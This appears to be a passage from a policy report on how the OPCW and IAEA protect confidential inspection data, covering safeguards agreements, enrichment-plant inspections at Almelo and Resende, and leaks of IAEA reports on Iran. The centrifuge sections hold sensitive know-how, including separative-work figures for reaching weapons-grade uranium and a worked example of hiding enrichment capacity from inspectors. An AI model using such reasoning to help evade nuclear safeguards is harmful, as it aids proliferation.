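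The dispute over secrecy has continued since the investigation ended. ScheerPost claims that during Whelan's case, the OPCW admitted concealing both the advice of German experts and the fact that it had consulted them. The OPCW could say that it hides its experts' identities to protect them. But to someone who already distrusts the OPCW, the same practice looks like a way to hide inconvenient advice, and readers can't tell from a HIGHLY PROTECTED marking which explanation is right.

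The OPCW could have reduced this damage without publishing the file. It let two outsiders see its secrets to investigate the leak, and it could have let two engineers see them to compare Henderson's calculations with those of the three experts. The engineers could then have told member states whether the mission had a good answer to him. This wouldn't have satisfied Russia or Syria, but it might have satisfied some of the inspectors, and it would have given governments without a stake in the dispute something better than the Secretariat's word.

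Chemical companies have their own interest in such a procedure. Suppose an inspector at the thiodiglycol factory becomes convinced that part of the output is missing and that his team leader is ignoring it. If he has nowhere to take his calculations, he may copy the process flow diagram and show it to a professor he trusts. Even if he is acting in good faith and is right about the missing chemical, the company's most valuable secret would then be on somebody else's computer.

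## How the IAEA protects safeguards information

The IAEA gives other governments much less raw data than the OPCW does, but it publishes less about how it protects that data. A nuclear company therefore has few ways to check whether the IAEA keeps its firm written promise of secrecy. States strengthened that promise several times as they let inspectors see more.

### From the Statute to the model agreement

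Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. It makes an exception for their responsibilities to the IAEA, so an inspector can still report to colleagues. The article sets no penalty and doesn't cover the diplomats on the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that supervises safeguards.

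In 1965, the Board adopted a general safeguards system, whose 1968 version appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The IAEA promised to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Staff could pass a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues authorised by the Director General to know it for their safeguards duties. The OPCW adopted a need-to-know rule three decades later. The IAEA could request only the design data it needed and had to keep inspections to a minimum. Agreements of this older type still apply in India, Israel and Pakistan.

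The 1972 model agreement (INFCIRC/153) extends the promise to "other confidential information". The 1965 system let the Board decide by itself to publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards, but the model agreement also requires the consent of the states directly concerned. The IAEA may give specific information about a state only to the Board and to staff who need it, and only as far as safeguards require.

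The agreement also limits inspectors. On a routine inspection, they may go only to agreed "strategic points" in the plant and read the relevant records. A government can also reject a proposed inspector, for instance because he used to work for a foreign competitor. The agreement does not let the government reject the analysts in Vienna who later read the inspector's findings.

### Drawings that stay in the country

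Paragraph 8 of the model agreement lets a state keep design information that it considers too sensitive to send to Vienna. If the state asks, IAEA staff must be prepared to study the documents on the state's premises. The documents can stay there provided that the IAEA can easily come back and look at them again.

This reduces the number of copies a thief could reach. The OPCW's rules similarly let a chemical plant keep its process flow diagram on site. It also slows the IAEA down, because when an analyst in Vienna notices something odd in a plant's accounts, somebody has to travel to check the drawing. The paragraph covers only design information, so the monthly accounts still go to Vienna.

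Companies in the United States can ask for this treatment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, normally forwards companies' safeguards data to the IAEA. Under the NRC's *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a rule that dates from 1980, a company can ask the NRC not to physically send particularly sensitive information that the company normally keeps confidential.

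Suppose an American maker of reactor fuel has designed a furnace that wastes less uranium than its competitors' furnaces, and it doesn't want the drawing sent to the IAEA. The company must make that request when it submits the drawing to the NRC, identify the sensitive parts and explain its reasons in full. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets, which presumably makes a refusal more likely. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a place where IAEA staff can readily examine the drawing.

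The company could easily overlook that asking the NRC to keep the drawing from the American public and asking it to keep the drawing from the IAEA are separate requests. If the company filed only the first, the NRC would still send the drawing to the IAEA.

The NRC can also decide that the IAEA should not see certain information, if the safeguards agreements allow it. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States can exclude activities of direct national security significance from safeguards. Japan and Germany cannot offer their companies such a general exclusion.

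A separate NRC rule, *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency or by participants*, covers visits to sites with classified information. A company must let an IAEA representative see classified national security information relevant to the visit, but only if the NRC has authorised that person in writing. The company can therefore check each visitor's authorisation before giving access, which is more control than it has over files the IAEA holds in Vienna.

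### What the Additional Protocol added

The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors access to many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice. States agreed to this after Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who saw only what it declared. In return, they wanted better protection for their secrets.

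Article 7 provides part of that protection through managed access. A state can request it to prevent the spread of information that would help someone build a bomb, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. An earlier draft also listed national security as a reason. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) recounts that the negotiators dropped the phrase after Australia objected that states could interpret it in various ways.

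The state decides what is commercially sensitive, and the IAEA decides what its inspectors need to do. If the fuel company's furnace stood in a Japanese plant, Japan could insist on covering it, and the inspectors could not dispute that it was a trade secret. But if they needed to look behind the cover to be confident that nobody was hiding nuclear material there, Japan could not use managed access to stop them. Managed access applies only to what inspectors see, and as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, it doesn't excuse a state from declaring anything.

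States may tell the IAEA in advance where they expect to need managed access. In field trials, states did this easily, and it helped avoid surprises. If a state has not given notice, it may have only two hours to agree with inspectors on what to cover. The negotiators left that problem to later arrangements between each state and the IAEA.

The protocol's Article 15 deals with the information once the IAEA has it. In July 1996, Japan complained that the draft promised a "stringent regime" without saying what it would contain, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality. Other governments then proposed additions:

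- Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws.
- Spain wanted the text to set out the IAEA's responsibility if it failed to keep information secret.
- Brazil wanted the IAEA and the affected state to use all available means against the people responsible.
- South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the rules and check that inspectors followed them.

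None of these four ideas is in the final text. Article 15 requires general principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve these rules and review them periodically. The Secretariat had argued that practical measures would need constant improvement, so the protocol shouldn't make them permanent.

That argument is a good one for passwords and locks, but it is much weaker for penalties and responsibility, which don't go out of date in the same way. Germany's proposal would have been especially useful because it would have filled the gap in national laws that also hampers prosecutions of former OPCW inspectors.

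### Rules that outsiders can't read

The Secretariat set out the internal rules in a paper for the Board, GOV/2897, dated 13 February 1997. The Board generally endorsed them in March but asked for improvements, and the Secretariat added measures in GOV/2959 that November. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) still cites both papers for a description of the regime.

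The IAEA doesn't seem to have published either of them. Board papers often have restricted circulation. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how the Secretariat plans its work in each state. It is marked "For official use only", but anyone can read a copy on the blog Arms Control Law.

The 2025 report outlines the regime. The IAEA classifies safeguards information, gives staff access on a need-to-know basis, and protects its computers with several layers of security. It keeps the more highly classified information on a network that is not connected to the internet. Staff receive security training, and the IAEA regularly tests whether the training works. The Department of Safeguards, which uses the information, also writes and administers the policies that protect it.

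The report doesn't name the classification levels or explain what harm each is meant to prevent. Public documents don't make clear how long a classification lasts or who can change it. All staff take an oath of service when they join. In 1996, the Secretariat said it was considering penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a 1998 Board paper included notices to staff about their obligations. But a company can't find out which penalties the Board finally adopted, or what would happen to a retired inspector who sold the company's furnace design.

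The IAEA could reasonably keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of its computer network would help an intruder. But the OPCW publishes its own definitions of classification levels and its list of penalties. If the IAEA did the same, it would help an intruder very little, and a known penalty deters better than an unknown one.

### One fuel plant's accounts

Suppose the Japanese fuel plant receives 400 tonnes of enriched uranium in a year. It ships 388 tonnes in finished fuel and has 12 tonnes left as scrap, so its scrap rate is 3%. A competitor with a rate of 5% would like to know this, because recovering scrap costs money and a lower rate suggests a better process.

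The company reports the figures to the Japanese government, which sends them to the IAEA in Vienna. The IAEA encourages states to use its State Declarations Portal, a secure website launched in 2017. By June 2025, 127 states had joined, along with the European Commission and the Brazilian–Argentine accounting agency. That was nearly twice the number of states using the OPCW's secure channel six months earlier. The portal also handles design information, and it logs every exchange.

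When inspectors visit the plant to check its records, they may take samples for the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or for other laboratories in a network across 13 countries. A sample from Japan could therefore go to a country with a competing fuel company, although the IAEA normally labels samples with a code instead of the plant's name. Cameras and instruments at some plants also send data directly to the IAEA, which saves inspectors a journey but gives the IAEA more data to protect.

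Analysts in Vienna check whether the 388 and 12 tonnes add up to the 400, within measurement error. A state evaluation group of specialists compares the result with everything else the IAEA knows about Japan, including satellite images and trade data. This group probably knows more about the country's nuclear industry than any company in it, so a leak from one of the group's members could be far worse than a leak from an inspector.

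Departmental committees review the group's report, and the Secretariat draws its yearly conclusion, which doesn't mention the 12 tonnes of scrap. If the Secretariat has finished its evaluation and found no sign of diverted material or undeclared nuclear activities, it concludes that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. If it is still looking for undeclared activities, its conclusion covers only declared material.

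| Reader | What the reader normally receives |
|---|---|
| The plant's own government | Inspection results and conclusions. Under the Additional Protocol, also a list of activities within 60 days, results on open questions within 30 days of the IAEA establishing them, and a yearly conclusion |
| The Board of Governors | A yearly Safeguards Implementation Report with the conclusions, the number and type of facilities, and the effort and cost of inspections. Also details about a particular state where safeguards require them |
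| Other governments | No general right to the plant's accounts or design. The IAEA may ask an importing state to confirm what an exporting state has reported about specialised equipment |
| The public | A short Safeguards Statement with a background section and summary, once the Board authorises their release |

The table omits the company because the IAEA reports to the company's government. Even the government may learn little about a routine visit. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat told negotiators in 1997 that it didn't report detailed inspection results unless it had found a discrepancy or another problem.

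The Board is also less separate from other governments than the table suggests, because its members are governments. If inspectors suspected that the plant was hiding uranium, the Director General could give the Board details of its operations, and diplomats from countries with competing fuel companies would read them. Some Board reports have also reached the press. A company therefore has much weaker protection when its plant is under suspicion.

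### Where the OPCW differs

Unlike OPCW members, IAEA members have no general right to see one another's declarations. This protects a company's secrets from its rivals' governments. But a government that doubts the IAEA's conclusion about a neighbour can't ask for the neighbour's accounts and check the figures itself.

Anyone can read the OPCW's Policy and the Confidentiality Annex, so its rules are easier to study than the IAEA's. A company in a dispute with the OPCW can look up what the Director-General must investigate and which penalties exist. Article 15 requires the IAEA to have procedures for breaches, but a nuclear company can't look up what they are.

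The IAEA also has no counterpart to the Confidentiality Commission, since South Korea's proposal failed, but the model agreement lets either side take most disputes about its meaning or application to an arbitral tribunal. Each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the tribunal's decision is binding. A government that accused the IAEA of breaking its promise of secrecy could probably use this procedure. On paper, a binding decision is better than the Commission's non-binding recommendations.

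The rules on liability also favour nuclear states. Paragraph 17 of the model agreement requires the parties to settle claims for damage from safeguards under international law, except for damage from a nuclear accident. The Secretariat cited this paragraph when states asked in 1996 what would happen if the IAEA broke its obligations. The agreement has nothing like the chemical treaty's paragraph 22, which frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. Compensation still isn't guaranteed, because the company's government would have to bring the claim and prove that the leak came from the IAEA.

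### Checking conclusions without the data

People outside the IAEA can read its conclusion about a country but not the evidence for it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) that this problem had worsened even for governments. It compared the Safeguards Implementation Reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015, which the IAEA doesn't publish in full.

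The report for 2000 showed how often inspectors had met their own goal. At each plant, they had to do enough checks to conclude that nobody had diverted the amount of material needed for a bomb. They fully met this goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, but at only six of the nine enrichment plants. The report also analysed each failure without naming the plant or the country.

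By 2010, the report gave less detail, though it still included the number of plants that had met their objectives. The 2015 report counted inspections and days of work. A diplomat could learn from it that a group of five enrichment plants had received 81 inspections, but not how many of their goals the inspectors had met.

A missed goal may mean only that a camera failed, not that anyone stole uranium. But a reader told that all material in a country stayed in peaceful use would want to know whether inspectors had completed the checks behind that statement. FDD accepts that the IAEA must protect confidential information and asks it to report performance within that limit.

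The best reply is that the IAEA now works out how each country could make a bomb and how long that would take, and sets targets for detecting each step, instead of judging every country by the same checklist. Readers would therefore learn less about a country as a whole from a plant's score under the old checklist, and FDD itself attributes part of the change to an earlier stage of this shift. If the new targets and the failures to meet them were published, a government could also see where inspectors were least likely to catch it cheating.

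States also object to openness. Iran has argued that releasing classified safeguards information about a member's nuclear material, activities and facilities affects that member's rights and national security. Iran has more reason than most states to want less publicity, but the model agreement supports the legal part of its argument, since even summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards can be published only if the states concerned agree.

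Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for leaving out the old totals. The share of goals met at 38 fuel and conversion plants around the world reveals nothing useful about any one plant's scrap rate. The reprocessing figures could reveal more, because only four plants were under safeguards in 2000 and an expert might guess which one had missed its goal. Even then, the expert would learn about a failed inspection rather than the company's process.

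The IAEA checks its own work through the committees and through special teams that review the evaluations of a few selected states each year. The Secretariat has also explained its latest planning method to 25 Board members and described it publicly. Outsiders can now judge the method fairly well, but they have to trust the IAEA's staff on whether the evidence supports the conclusion about a particular country.

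### AI tools and safeguards data

In January 2025, the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI in safeguards. Its summary of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), says little about confidential data. It lists information security among the considerations specific to safeguards and warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, need strong controls against unauthorised access and manipulation of data. AI tools may help analysts, but people must remain in control of the findings, and the tools must not recommend safeguards conclusions.

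The workshop's most useful technical advice for confidentiality, apparently given for other reasons, came from its comparison of two ways to teach a language model about a specialised subject. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on the documents. The workshop noted that retrieval gives references to its sources, whereas fine-tuning takes a lot of resources and needs regular updates.

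Retrieval also fits the need-to-know rule much better than fine-tuning. The documents stay in a database, and the system can check whether the analyst has permission to open each one before passing it to the model. If engineers had fine-tuned a model on the Japanese plant's accounts, the model might reveal the 3% scrap rate to any user, and they would have no simple way to give one analyst access to that figure and deny it to another.

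The IAEA introduced its offline chatbot mainly for administrative work, where the risk to companies is fairly small. The agency also uses AI on information from plants, to help enter paper declarations into its systems and to review surveillance footage. By mid-2025 it had authorised the AI review of footage at seven facilities in Canada. Software that picks out the few minutes in which something moved may even improve confidentiality, because inspectors then have less reason to watch hours of film from inside a company's building. However, engineers still need images to train the software. The workshop suggested experimenting with artificial images to supplement the real footage, which could also reduce the number of real pictures that engineers have to see.

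## Inspecting enrichment plants without revealing centrifuge designs

The IAEA's promise of secrecy is hardest to keep at uranium enrichment plants. The centrifuge design is the operating company's most valuable secret, and a stolen design could help a government build a nuclear bomb. But inspectors have good reasons to enter the halls where the centrifuges run. Governments and inspectors argued for more than a decade over access to these halls, and Brazil reopened the argument in 2004.

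### What a centrifuge plant does

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, so the gas near the centre contains a little more uranium-235. One centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. Workers connect steel cylinders of natural uranium at feed stations and fill other cylinders with the enriched product and the depleted waste, called tails, at withdrawal stations.

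The centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb. The imaginary plant from earlier has 15,000 centrifuges, which deliver 687,000 separative work units a year. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Making that much at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,800 units, or about three days of the plant's work. Starting from 650 kg of the plant's own 4.5% product, it takes about 1,300 units, or less than a day. In practice it would take longer, because the operators would have to rearrange the pipes or run the gas through the centrifuges several times.

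Urenco, the enrichment company founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, shows how little separates the two uses. The founding states' Treaty of Almelo bans it from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. But the ban doesn't cover highly enriched fuel for naval reactors, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) points out.

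A leaked design is also more dangerous than most trade secrets. In 2004, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

According to the IAEA's guide for designers of enrichment plants, inspectors must be able to detect in good time whether anyone is:

- diverting declared uranium from the plant;
- feeding undeclared uranium through the plant to make undeclared product at normal enrichment levels;
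- enriching uranium above the declared maximum, especially to the levels a bomb needs.

### The deadlock at Almelo

Soon after safeguards agreements with Euratom's members took effect, IAEA inspectors asked to enter Urenco's plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and its operator refused. A former IAEA official recalled this in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Inspectors could work outside, but he said this couldn't assure them that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

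The Netherlands couldn't easily settle the matter alone. An inspector in the Dutch halls might see technology that was also important to Britain and West Germany, and the Treaty of Almelo has rules on protecting information as well as on safeguards (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany in the early 1980s, along with the IAEA and Euratom. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used government documents to show that Urenco's three founders struggled to agree among themselves. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would act on its threat to settle the terms for Almelo without them. Walker concedes that the partnership probably slowed the talks. But he thinks that joint ownership itself made the spread of weapons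 less likely, and that joint ownership and the eventual compromise were together worth more than a deal the Dutch might have made alone.

### Options from the roof to the hall floor

An American team prepared one set of options for the project, based on a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, places and ways of using them. They judged 84 relevant and practicable, and condensed these into ten strategies.

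In the least intrusive strategy, inspectors would put radiation detectors on the roof. Decay products of uranium-238 give off gamma rays that can pass through a good deal of material, so a detector might pick up an unexplained store of uranium below. In other strategies, inspectors would measure through openings in the walls or from an overhead crane reached by covered stairs. Plant staff could also carry sealed instruments through the hall while the inspector waited outside, and a separate device would record where they took each measurement.

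The most intrusive strategy let inspectors walk through the plant with their own instruments at intervals of a week to a month. Gordon and colleagues thought it was the most likely both to detect misuse and to reveal important technology. They hadn't yet tested how well any of the strategies would work.

They rejected one cheaper idea, in which an employee would carry a video camera to places the inspector chose, because the plant could easily fake the footage. The plant would control both the camera and the recorder, so it could film one pipe and claim it was another.

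Even the strategies that kept inspectors outside might require an occasional look inside to confirm their assumptions. For example, a rooftop detector might miss a hidden store of uranium if someone put shielding around it. Six of the ten strategies also relied on features of the Portsmouth buildings or cascades, and might not have worked at Almelo.

### A few visits without warning

The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. At plants that declare enrichment of no more than 5%, inspectors do much of their work outside the centrifuge halls, but several times a year they can ask to enter the halls without advance notice. The plant must let them in within two hours.

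The two hours give the operator time to stop sensitive work and put away drawings or centrifuge parts, but should be too short to remove an undeclared feed station, restore the original pipes and hide the uranium. If the operator had two weeks, the visit would show little about what the plant had been doing before inspectors asked to enter.

Once inside, inspectors follow an agreed route that keeps sensitive equipment out of sight but lets them see the pipes they need to check. They look for undeclared places to add or remove uranium, unexplained pipes leaving the cascade area, and changes to the declared layout. They can also measure the gamma rays from pipes that carry enriched gas out of the cascades. To trust this measurement, they must trace the pipe back to its cascade, because the operator could otherwise show them a pipe that contained only ordinary fuel material.

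Inspectors can do all of this without seeing inside a centrifuge, and they can check the plant's accounts without entering the halls. The imaginary plant takes in about 922 tonnes of natural uranium a year and turns it into 100 tonnes of product and 822 tonnes of tails. Inspectors weigh cylinders and take samples to check whether the total uranium and the uranium-235 both add up.

The IAEA wants all shipments and receipts to be available for checking, and it aims to check at least 20% of the flow, chosen at random. A single falsified cylinder has a one-in-five chance of being in a 20% sample. However, the fuel plant that receives the cylinder will also weigh it, and inspectors check the enrichment plant's whole inventory once a year.

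| What inspectors must rule out | What they check instead of the centrifuge | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of declared uranium | The weight and enrichment of feed, product and tails | Losses within the measurement error, including uranium left in the equipment |
| Undeclared production at normal enrichment | Extra cylinders, feed points and pipes | How much the plant could make with uranium that inspectors don't know about |
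| Enrichment above the declared level | Radiation from the pipes, samples and the layout of the cascades | What happens between visits, unless it leaves traces or an instrument records it |

### Brazil covers its centrifuges

Brazil's state nuclear company built an enrichment plant at Resende with centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. Brazil had joined the NPT in 1998 but had no Additional Protocol, so it couldn't rely on that protocol's managed-access rules. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazilian officials reportedly denied IAEA staff access to the plant twice in early 2004.

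Inspectors who visited Brazil's enrichment plant in April could not see many of the centrifuge components. Brazil offered to let them test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the surrounding area. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure that nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme.

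Brazil argued that competitors could steal its technology if inspectors saw it. It also reportedly worried that two hours wouldn't be enough to cover the sensitive parts before an unannounced visit. It claimed that its equipment was up to 30% more efficient than earlier designs and that its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one. Critics replied that Urenco had tried such a bearing design and dropped it as inefficient. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, because the secrecy also hid how well the centrifuges worked.

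Some suspected that Brazil was hiding where its centrifuge design came from. Squassoni and Fite describe persistent rumours that it was based on Urenco's G-2 centrifuge or on a Pakistani design. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was "100 percent Brazilian". The rumours were easier to believe because Brazil's military had begun a secret nuclear programme in 1979, under which the navy had developed centrifuges. But the rumours weren't proof, and a company with an original design would also have wanted to cover its centrifuges.

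Palmer and Milhollin warned in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) that the plant could fuel several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it for that. They also thought the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. José Bustani, a Brazilian ambassador and the OPCW's first Director-General, called it unacceptable to compare Brazil with countries that had recently admitted secret nuclear activities.

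### The settlement at Resende

By October, the two sides were closer to an agreement. The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission said on 18 October that the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". Brazil would show inspectors the pipes and valves but keep other components behind panels, according to the Arms Control Association.

Three inspectors came the next day. According to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), they were to determine whether the restrictions would impede their work. Brazil's nuclear chief said they could also check whether the plant matched the design information sent to the IAEA. The visit was a good way to handle the dispute because inspectors could try out the panels before anyone agreed to them permanently.

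IAEA technicians returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the design. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* reported that Brazil then announced progress, but an IAEA spokeswoman was more cautious, saying the agency was still assessing the inspection approach. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that the plant would begin with six to eight months of limited production while engineers made final adjustments.

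Brazil apparently won the right to cover the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for later modules. The new casings would presumably hide the bearings without panels that also hid other things. In return, Squassoni and Fite report, the plan included extra seals, cameras or similar measures at key points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. Brazil began feeding in uranium for tests in February 2005 and inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

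### When a part may stay hidden

The agreements on Almelo and Resende apply much the same test. A company may hide an item if inspectors can use another measurement to find out what they wanted to learn by seeing it. Inspectors must be able to trust that measurement and get the result soon enough to act on it.

Brazil's plan to cover its centrifuge bearings passes most of this test. Uranium doesn't enter or leave a centrifuge through the bearing, so an inspector who can see the pipes and measure the gas learns little more about diversion by looking at the bearing. If Brazil had covered the pipes as well, the plan would have failed, because inspectors couldn't have ruled out an extra connection behind the panels.

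But a better bearing may let a centrifuge spin faster and enrich more uranium, so a cover can also hide how much the plant could enrich. Critics of the Hexapartite approach object that the IAEA doesn't verify how much each centrifuge can enrich. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and secretly use the undeclared part.

Suppose each of the imaginary plant's 15,000 centrifuges can deliver 50 units a year instead of the 46 that its accounts imply. The hidden capacity would be 60,000 units a year. With about 80 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium, the plant could make almost nine more tonnes of 4.5% product, enough for about 13 bombs after further enrichment elsewhere.

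The declared accounts would still balance, because the extra uranium wouldn't appear in them. Radiation from the pipes would also look normal, because the enrichment level wouldn't have changed. At some plants, the IAEA compares the declared output with the plant's designed capacity, but this doesn't help if the operator has understated the capacity. Measuring the capacity independently would reveal to inspectors the number that the company most wants to keep secret.

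Inspectors can partly get around this by watching what goes in and out. The 80 tonnes would fill about ten of the largest standard cylinders, and somebody would have to bring them in, connect them and take away the product. If cameras and seals cover every route, inspectors don't need to know exactly how good the centrifuges are. They keep asking to see the pipes because they have to be sure they have found every route.

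Infrequent visits are another weakness. If inspectors visit eight times a year at random times, they have about a 50% chance of arriving during a 30-day period of cheating, but only about a 6% chance of arriving during a three-day one. At a large plant that could make a bomb's worth of material in days, inspectors may arrive too late to prevent the cheating, even if they find evidence of it afterwards.

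The test measures uranium, so it also can't show whether Brazil's engineers copied a centrifuge from Urenco. Inspectors weren't asked to find out, because Brazil's safeguards agreement was about whether it misused nuclear material. The people best able to recognise a copy probably worked for Urenco, one of the competitors Brazil had most reason to fear. An Additional Protocol would have required Brazil to declare more about centrifuge manufacture, though not to prove who had invented the design. During the dispute, Brazil's ambassador to Washington said that his government was studying such a protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*.

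Resende is a less worrying precedent for Iran if the IAEA applies the test strictly. Iran could then cite Resende to justify hiding a bearing, but it would also have to accept the measurements that made the cover tolerable there. Inspectors could still reasonably ask for more evidence from a government that had hidden nuclear work before, since a single camera or seal can fail or be defeated.

### What newer monitoring has changed

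Since 1996, the IAEA has swiped surfaces at enrichment plants for traces of uranium. Laboratories can find and measure particles smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, 2019). A plant that declares only fuel-grade uranium but makes weapons-grade uranium may be unable to clean away every particle, so inspectors depend less on arriving during the cheating. But swipes are much less helpful if the undeclared product has the same enrichment as the declared product.

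Instruments left in the plant can keep monitoring between visits. An enrichment monitor on a pipe can detect gas enriched above the declared level, while scales and cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations can record what workers connect and remove. Some instruments need pipes of a minimum diameter, so they don't suit every plant. Urenco's British plant at Capenhurst had removed its continuous enrichment monitor and was waiting for a replacement when the IAEA published its guide in 2019.

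The IAEA also uses a "mailbox" to make unannounced checks more useful. The operator records each cylinder's details, usually within a day of filling or disconnecting it, and can't change the record later. It then keeps the cylinder in a set place for an agreed time, so that inspectors can arrive at random and compare the cylinder with the record. An operator who has lied can't correct the entry when inspectors arrive. The mailbox gives the IAEA the same coverage with fewer days of inspection, without anyone having to look at a centrifuge.

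These methods make it easier to hide a centrifuge's design, but they can reveal its performance. A continuous record of the gas flow, enrichment levels and number of machines running could let an analyst estimate each centrifuge's output more accurately than a short walk through the hall would. The IAEA suggests that an inspector could, if necessary, review such data with plant staff present, so that it doesn't leave the site. Drawings that stay at the plant can be kept in a room sealed by both the IAEA and the government.

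The guide treats curtains and covers as a last resort, for when keeping inspectors away from a location isn't enough to protect a secret. It is better to plan the building so that inspectors can follow all the relevant pipes without passing the sensitive equipment. Designers can do this fairly cheaply before construction, but changing a finished plant is difficult and expensive.

The company and the IAEA still have to negotiate over new instruments, such as laser scanners. A scanner can make a precise three-dimensional model of a room and detect very small changes since the last visit, which would help inspectors find a new pipe. In a centrifuge hall, the scan could also record the dimensions and arrangement of the machines. The company might accept the scanner if it left out the covered areas and the model stayed at the plant under seal, but inspectors would then have to check by other means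 that nothing had changed behind the covers.

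## Leaks and theft of IAEA information

Nuclear companies ask to keep drawings at the plant because papers held in Vienna can get out. Some have, and most of the known cases concern Iran. Newspapers tend to call all of these cases IAEA leaks, but they involve information with very different readers:

- Board reports are summaries that the Director General sends to member governments before the Board of Governors meets. Reporters often have them the same day.
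- Safeguards data are the plant accounts, design information, camera recordings and sample results behind those summaries.
- Internal papers include the IAEA's own assessments, its plans for inspections and the intelligence that governments give it. The IAEA has accused Iran of collecting some of these.

The Japanese fuel plant's 3% scrap rate would be in the safeguards data. It might also appear in an internal assessment, but the IAEA would have no reason to include it in a Board report unless the plant came under suspicion.

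### Board reports in the press

On 27 February 2026, the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and news agencies described it the same day. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) revealed where the IAEA most wanted to look for near-bomb-grade uranium. Sentinel Colorado reported that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. This uranium was at 60% enrichment, and if Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb.

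The IAEA would have little chance of finding the source of such a leak, because it has about 180 members. If each government had only a 1% chance of showing a given report to a reporter, the chance that at least one did would be about 84%. Many governments also have a motive to leak. One that wants pressure on Iran benefits from a headline about Iran's uranium, and one that opposes the pressure may want reporters to notice the passages on Iran's cooperation.

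The secrecy of IAEA reports is often temporary. The agency's September 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, is marked "For official use only" but is now on its website. Leaking such a report mainly lets the public read it sooner.

In June 2025, Iran defended its record with figures from the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2024, which the IAEA doesn't publish in full. The agency circulated the figures in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said that 493 of the 682 inspections in a group of 32 states had taken place on its territory, so readers can work out that the other 31 states had 189 between them. This is harmless, but in a group of two or three states, a government that disclosed figures about its own plants could also reveal information about another state's.

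### The draft agreement on Parchin

The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested detonators for nuclear weapons at the Parchin military complex. Iran denied any work on nuclear weapons and had refused access for years. In July 2015, as six world powers were concluding a nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a "Road-map" to settle questions about Iran's past nuclear activities. The published text (IAEA, 2015) mentions "another separate arrangement regarding the issue of Parchin" but does not give its terms.

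Few people could lawfully read those terms. According to the Associated Press's *AP Exclusive* (2015), the six powers were not parties to the arrangement, but the IAEA briefed them on it. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports* says that Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, told Republican senators he had to keep the arrangement confidential.

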